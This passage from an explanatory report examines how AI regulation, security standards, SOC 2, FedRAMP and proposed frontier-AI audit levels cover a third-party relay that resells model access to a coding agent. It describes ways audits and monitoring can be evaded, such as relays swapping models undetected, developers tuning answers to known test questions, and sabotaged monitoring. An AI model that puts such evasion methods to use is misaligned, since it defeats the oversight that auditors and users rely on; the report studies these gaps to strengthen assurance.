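| EU AI Act, definition alone | Arguable | "Without undue delay" |
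| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 5 days for this kind of incident |

A narrow definition spares officials many minor reports, but it works badly for this kind of theft. A developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over downloadable weights, and harm might come months later, when it would be hard to trace to the theft. California's reporting duty would apply only after that harm, too late for the state to prepare.

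All these duties fall on the developer, and the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer learns of the incident. If the cloud company notices the copying first, its contract has to require it to tell the developer. None of the rules would cover a relay that steals a developer's passwords. If the relay also took personal data, European data-protection law could require a report, but for reasons unrelated to AI.

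### Where a relay fits in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must document the model and give companies building on it the information they need. A system provider does the same for a finished AI system, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. On the coding-agent path, Anthropic provides both the model and Claude Code, and the developer's company is the deployer. The company's gateway has no role of its own because it is part of how the deployer uses the system.

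The relay is harder to classify under the Act. It didn't develop the model and doesn't use it for its own work. The Act also covers distributors, but defines them as companies that make an AI *system* available, while a relay sells access to a bare model. If the relay put a chat website in front of the model under its own name, it would become a system provider. If it only resells access, it seems to have almost no duties under the Act.

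High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, are an exception. Under Article 25, the provider must have a written agreement with any supplier of tools, services or components used in the system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a recruitment company's screening tool reached its model through a relay, the relay's operator would have to sign such an agreement. That would probably rule out most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied, because it was unclear who operated them.

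Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. It is debatable whether a relay that the provider hired counts as unauthorised when it swaps the model, so the provider would be wise to state in the agreement that such a swap is unauthorised.

These duties will not apply for some time. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards before the high-risk rules apply.

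| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes a division of security duties that would fit relays better. Governments would require model developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Deployers include any organisation that serves models to end users, as many relays do. A relay that sells only to other relays might still not be covered.

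### What technical standards ask about boundaries

Technical standards deal with suppliers more directly than the AI Act does, but companies mostly follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general framework, under which an organisation maps the data flows that enter and leave its systems, lists the services that suppliers provide, and puts security requirements into their contracts. A company that followed this advice would have to include the relay on its map. NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to uses of AI such as single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue includes controls for monitoring traffic at a system's boundaries and for holding outside services to the organisation's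 requirements.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI. Developers and operators must analyse threats, carry out due diligence on outside components, and give an AI system only the permissions it needs. If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the operators so that they can include the threat in their own threat models, and the operators must tell users. This rule would have helped in several of the disputes above. It still lets developers exclude an attacker, but they have to disclose the exclusion.

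Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies, the BSI and ANSSI, published design principles in 2025 for applying zero trust to systems built on language models. Zero trust means that no component gets access merely because of its location in the network. The agencies recommend authenticating users and components, restricting what goes into and comes out of the model, and isolating it in a sandbox. They also advise against letting such systems run fully autonomously without human oversight. For the coding agent, these measures would put a boundary between the model's answer and the tools, regardless of who delivered the answer. They could limit what a dishonest relay achieves, but they couldn't show that the relay had changed anything.

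### Do declared threat models invite modest ones?

A company judged by the attackers it names has a reason to name weak ones. The most awkward example is Anthropic, which narrowed its standard in May 2025, just before it had to meet it. One company's low target can also justify another's, because Google DeepMind may treat a model's security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the move to Security Level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

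California's law does little to stop developers from promising weak protection. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. Because a company can be penalized for failing to protect its weights against nation-states only if it promised to do so, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

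The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" security whatever goal a company declares. The Code sets a minimum list of attackers and requires signatories to adopt a set of protections or equally effective alternatives. Signatories must also show the AI Office that the remaining risk, including the risk from theft, is acceptable. The Commission can demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

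This is a better answer than California's, but it relies on officials being willing to tell a company that its goal is too low. They have had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026. Dropping the SL3 floor also made their job harder, because they now have to argue about what is adequate for each model instead of pointing to a number. A fixed level, though, would have been too strict for some models and too lax for others.

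No rule yet requires the relay on the coding-agent path to declare which attackers it defends against. The company can ask for a declaration in its contract, and should check whether the list includes the relay's own staff and suppliers. The company has most reason to worry about these attackers, and a promise only to keep outsiders away from customers' traffic doesn't cover them.

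## What an audit covers when part of the system belongs to someone else

A contract records only what the relay promises, so the company would normally ask for an audit report as evidence that the relay keeps those promises. In an audit report, an independent firm gives its opinion on a system it has examined. The opinion applies only within the boundary stated in the report, and suppliers are usually outside it.

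### How a SOC 2 report leaves a supplier out

SOC 2 is a common type of report on a service company's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect its customers. Auditors follow rules from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A Type 2 report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often a year. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, which the audit firm Schellman signed in May 2026, shows the steps of such an audit.

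1. Management describes the system: its infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. OneTrust put one product inside the boundary and left out all its others.
2. Management chooses which of five categories the audit will cover. OneTrust chose security, availability and confidentiality. It left out privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.
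3. Management identifies any supplier whose controls it needs to keep its own promises. OneTrust named one, Amazon's cloud business AWS.
4. Management either includes that supplier in the audit or carves it out. OneTrust carved out AWS, so Schellman tested nothing there.
5. Management lists the types of control it expects the supplier to have. OneTrust expects AWS to restrict who can enter its buildings and log in to the underlying machines, and to protect the equipment from environmental damage.
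6. The auditor tests the firm's own controls and gives an opinion.

The controls in step 5 are called complementary subservice organization controls. A firm may also need its customers to carry out controls, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. These are called complementary user entity controls. The management statement in a report by ANS (2025), a British technology company, depends on both kinds.

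Let F mean that the firm's own controls work, U that the supplier's do, V that the customers' do, and G that the firm keeps its promises. The auditor provides evidence for F and for the conditional

(F and U and V) → G,

but none for U or V. Suppose a clean report makes a reader 95% sure of F, V isn't in doubt, and the reader is only 60% sure of U. If F and U are independent, the chance that all the conditions hold is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A more thorough audit of the firm could raise that to 60% at most.

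Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both organisations and the opinion covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* says few firms use this method. One reason is that it depends on the supplier's cooperation. Schellman advises carving a supplier out when its full cooperation isn't assured, and a relay with thousands of customers is unlikely to admit all their auditors.

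Accountants don't always allow this choice. The AICPA has a separate examination that covers a firm's whole cybersecurity programme. In that examination, management is responsible for every control, including those a third party performs, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

### The boundary in FedRAMP

The US government gives the seller less say over what an audit covers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services that handle agencies' unclassified information. Traditionally, it assessed what fell within an authorisation boundary, a line around everything an official was approving for use. According to Knox Systems, which sells help with the process, those rules cover any service that federal data reaches, so an outside logging service is in scope just as an in-house database is. If an outside service lacks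 its own FedRAMP authorisation, the assessors record it as a risk.

The term caused confusion. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* points out that an agency's own boundary always includes the agency's surroundings as well as the cloud service. Broad boundaries also led assessors to spend time on components that were unlikely to affect security. In an early FedRAMP draft of the replacement, a service was in scope if it handled federal information or could directly affect that information's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

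The new rule, the Minimum Assessment Scope, took effect on 30 May 2025 for the programme's faster route, FedRAMP 20x. A limited pilot for the older route began a month later, according to FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025). Two authorised services can therefore have boundaries drawn under different rules, and a buyer has to check which rule applied.

FedRAMP can review AI services faster, but it doesn't change their boundary. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* describes a fast track, with a target of about 60 days, for conversational AI that federal workers use routinely. The fast track moves a service up the queue without changing its security duties. If an agency's chatbot sent prompts through a relay, the relay would meet both tests in the early draft, because it reads the prompts and can alter the answers. Under SOC 2, the chatbot's seller could carve the same relay out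 of the audit.

### A clean report on the coding-agent path

Suppose the developer's company sells online software and its customers ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The company's developers write that software with the coding agent, so management includes the gateway in the system. Management carves out the relay and chooses security and confidentiality as the categories the audit will cover. The auditor finds no problems.

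| Claim | Status in the report | What would help close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff could change the gateway during the year | Supported by tests | Nothing more needed |
| The company reviewed the relay's own audit report | Supported, if management listed this as a control | The review itself, to see what it found |
| The relay limits which of its staff can read traffic | Stated assumption | The relay's own Type 2 report for the same period |
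| Customers perform the controls assigned to them | Stated assumption | Each customer's own records |
| The relay returns the provider's answers unaltered | Silent assumption | An attestation of the relay's program, or answers signed by the provider |
| The relay uses the model the company ordered and bills correctly | Silent assumption | A signed record of each request's route and usage |
| The relay's own suppliers are honest | Silent assumption | A list of those suppliers, with a report on each |
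| Nothing important has changed since the period ended | Silent assumption | A letter from management, which the auditor won't have tested |

The integrity of answers is an unstated assumption because management didn't include processing integrity in the audit. If it had, the company would list accuracy among the controls it expects of the relay, but nobody would test the relay. The relay's own SOC 2 report would be better evidence, though it might carve out the relay's upstream supplier. A reader would then have to follow the chain of reports to a party that somebody has examined.

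Two reports can also each assign the same job to the other firm. For example, the relay might expect its customers to replace their keys regularly, while the company expects the relay to do it. Schellman tells firms that carve out a supplier to look in the supplier's report for a qualified opinion, failed controls that affect their service, and duties assigned to customers. It also tells them to check that they are performing those duties.

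Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that a carve-out must describe the supplier's services and the types of control expected there, so a reader of the company's report would at least learn that the relay exists. But if management decided in step 3 that it could keep its promises without relying on the relay's controls, it could treat the relay as an ordinary vendor, and the report might never mention it.

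The auditor's report is somewhat relevant to the unexplained library. If the auditor tested who could edit the gateway's log, the log is better evidence of what arrived from the relay, but not of what the provider sent.

Even inside its boundary, a SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance about controls, not proof that nobody has broken in. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, yet the poisoned releases of March 2026 appeared under its name. According to TechInformed, the compliance company Delve had reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Four days before the attack, Delve responded to an anonymous post by denying that it issued "fake" SOC 2 reports and saying that independent licensed auditors write all the final opinions. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek both certifications again. Its report could cover how the project builds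 its releases, but if a company runs LiteLLM on its own servers, that copy and its settings lie inside the company's own boundary.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Audits of AI developers have fewer settled rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor saw and how far readers can rely on the conclusion.

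| Level | Access and evidence | What it can expose | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system over weeks or a few months, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Obvious gaps between stated policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Favourable test results picked from a larger set, and policies that staff don't follow | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
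| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Fairly small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards, selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

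Each higher level removes assumptions from S. Auditors at AAL-1 take the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they gather most of the evidence themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they assume only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain business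 from the proposal, which is a reason to check the recommendations carefully, although the limits in the last column are evidence against overselling.

The levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor may examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier internal one, or test a configuration that the developer changes a week later. Safe components can form an unsafe system, and a developer can protect its public API well but its weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the developer as a whole. Even so, an AAL-4 audit of Anthropic would not cover an independent relay that resells access to Claude.

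### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs. At the time, most outside audits of leading models relied on this kind of access. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so rare failures and hidden triggers are easy to miss. With black-box access, an auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

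Casper and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal activity. It lets auditors use more efficient attacks, study the mechanisms behind an answer, and retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, internal test results and details of deployment. Neither can replace the other. For example, reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how the developer tested it. To limit the risk of theft, a developer can let auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy it.

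*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries are easy to repeat, expose fewer secrets, and show how the system behaves in practice, whatever its design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum needn't be sufficient. Black-box access is especially useful when intermediaries are involved, because inspecting the weights at the provider can't reveal that a relay has substituted another model. Queries sent through the relay could expose the substitution, as long as the relay doesn't recognise them as a test.

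Access has since widened a little. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as including access to the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, as well as the ability to switch some filters off. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an auditor and a developer run a test inside a secure enclave without revealing their secrets to each other, though so far only on small systems that aren't in production.

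### Who should draw the boundary

In a SOC 2 audit, the audited firm decides what the audit covers. The firm knows its own system best, including suppliers that an outsider might never find, and it can keep the audit affordable. It also has the most to gain from leaving out whatever is likely to fail.

AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, has the same problem. It doesn't define "agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools, data flows and setting the certificate covers, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the standard does require a process for checking the companies that supply the underlying models, including their security and data handling. That process could lead a vendor to ask its relay some useful questions, but an auditor can confirm that the process exists without testing the relay.

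Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI rather than the agent itself. Elevate's *ISO 42001 Vendor Governance* presents the standard as a framework for managing AI suppliers too. A certificate may therefore show that a company has procedures for choosing a relay, but not that the relay it chose is honest.

Letting auditors decide what to examine would make it harder to hide a weak part. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. At AAL-3, auditors could examine any part of the developer, and they would count it against the developer if it refused access without good reason. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, auditors of combined AI systems should similarly check whether earlier assessments evaluated the connected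 third-party models and services.

The main objection is that the audited firm usually chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business, so one that insists on including an awkward supplier may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone other than the developer to pay for AAL-3 audits. AIUC has more conflicts of interest than most, because it writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would pay for failures. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA joined AIUC in offering an AI certification in October 2026. If the AICPA also took over accrediting the auditors, one of these conflicts would go away.

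Payment alone isn't enough, because an auditor hired to examine the company has no right to enter the relay's premises. A regulator could require the relay to cooperate, and could apply one rule to every seller so that reports are comparable. US law already requires the government to publish guidance on FedRAMP's boundaries. But a regulator knows each system less well than its owner does, and a general rule can bring parts that hardly matter into the audit, as FedRAMP's older boundaries did. FedRAMP also covers only government purchasing, and under its guidance each agency decides whether a particular use is in scope.

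The best arrangement probably divides the work. A regulator, or a large customer if there is no regulator, would set the test for what belongs in the audit. FedRAMP's draft test is a good start because it is based on where the data goes. The firm would map its system against the test. The auditor could challenge that map and would have to name in the opinion every party that meets the test but that nobody examined. On the coding-agent path, that list would begin with the relay.

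The AICPA published a draft revision of its SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG has told clients to expect the changes to cover AI. The revision may not affect the choice between carving out a supplier and including it, because the draft concerns the criteria that a firm's controls must meet, and that choice falls under separate criteria for the system description.
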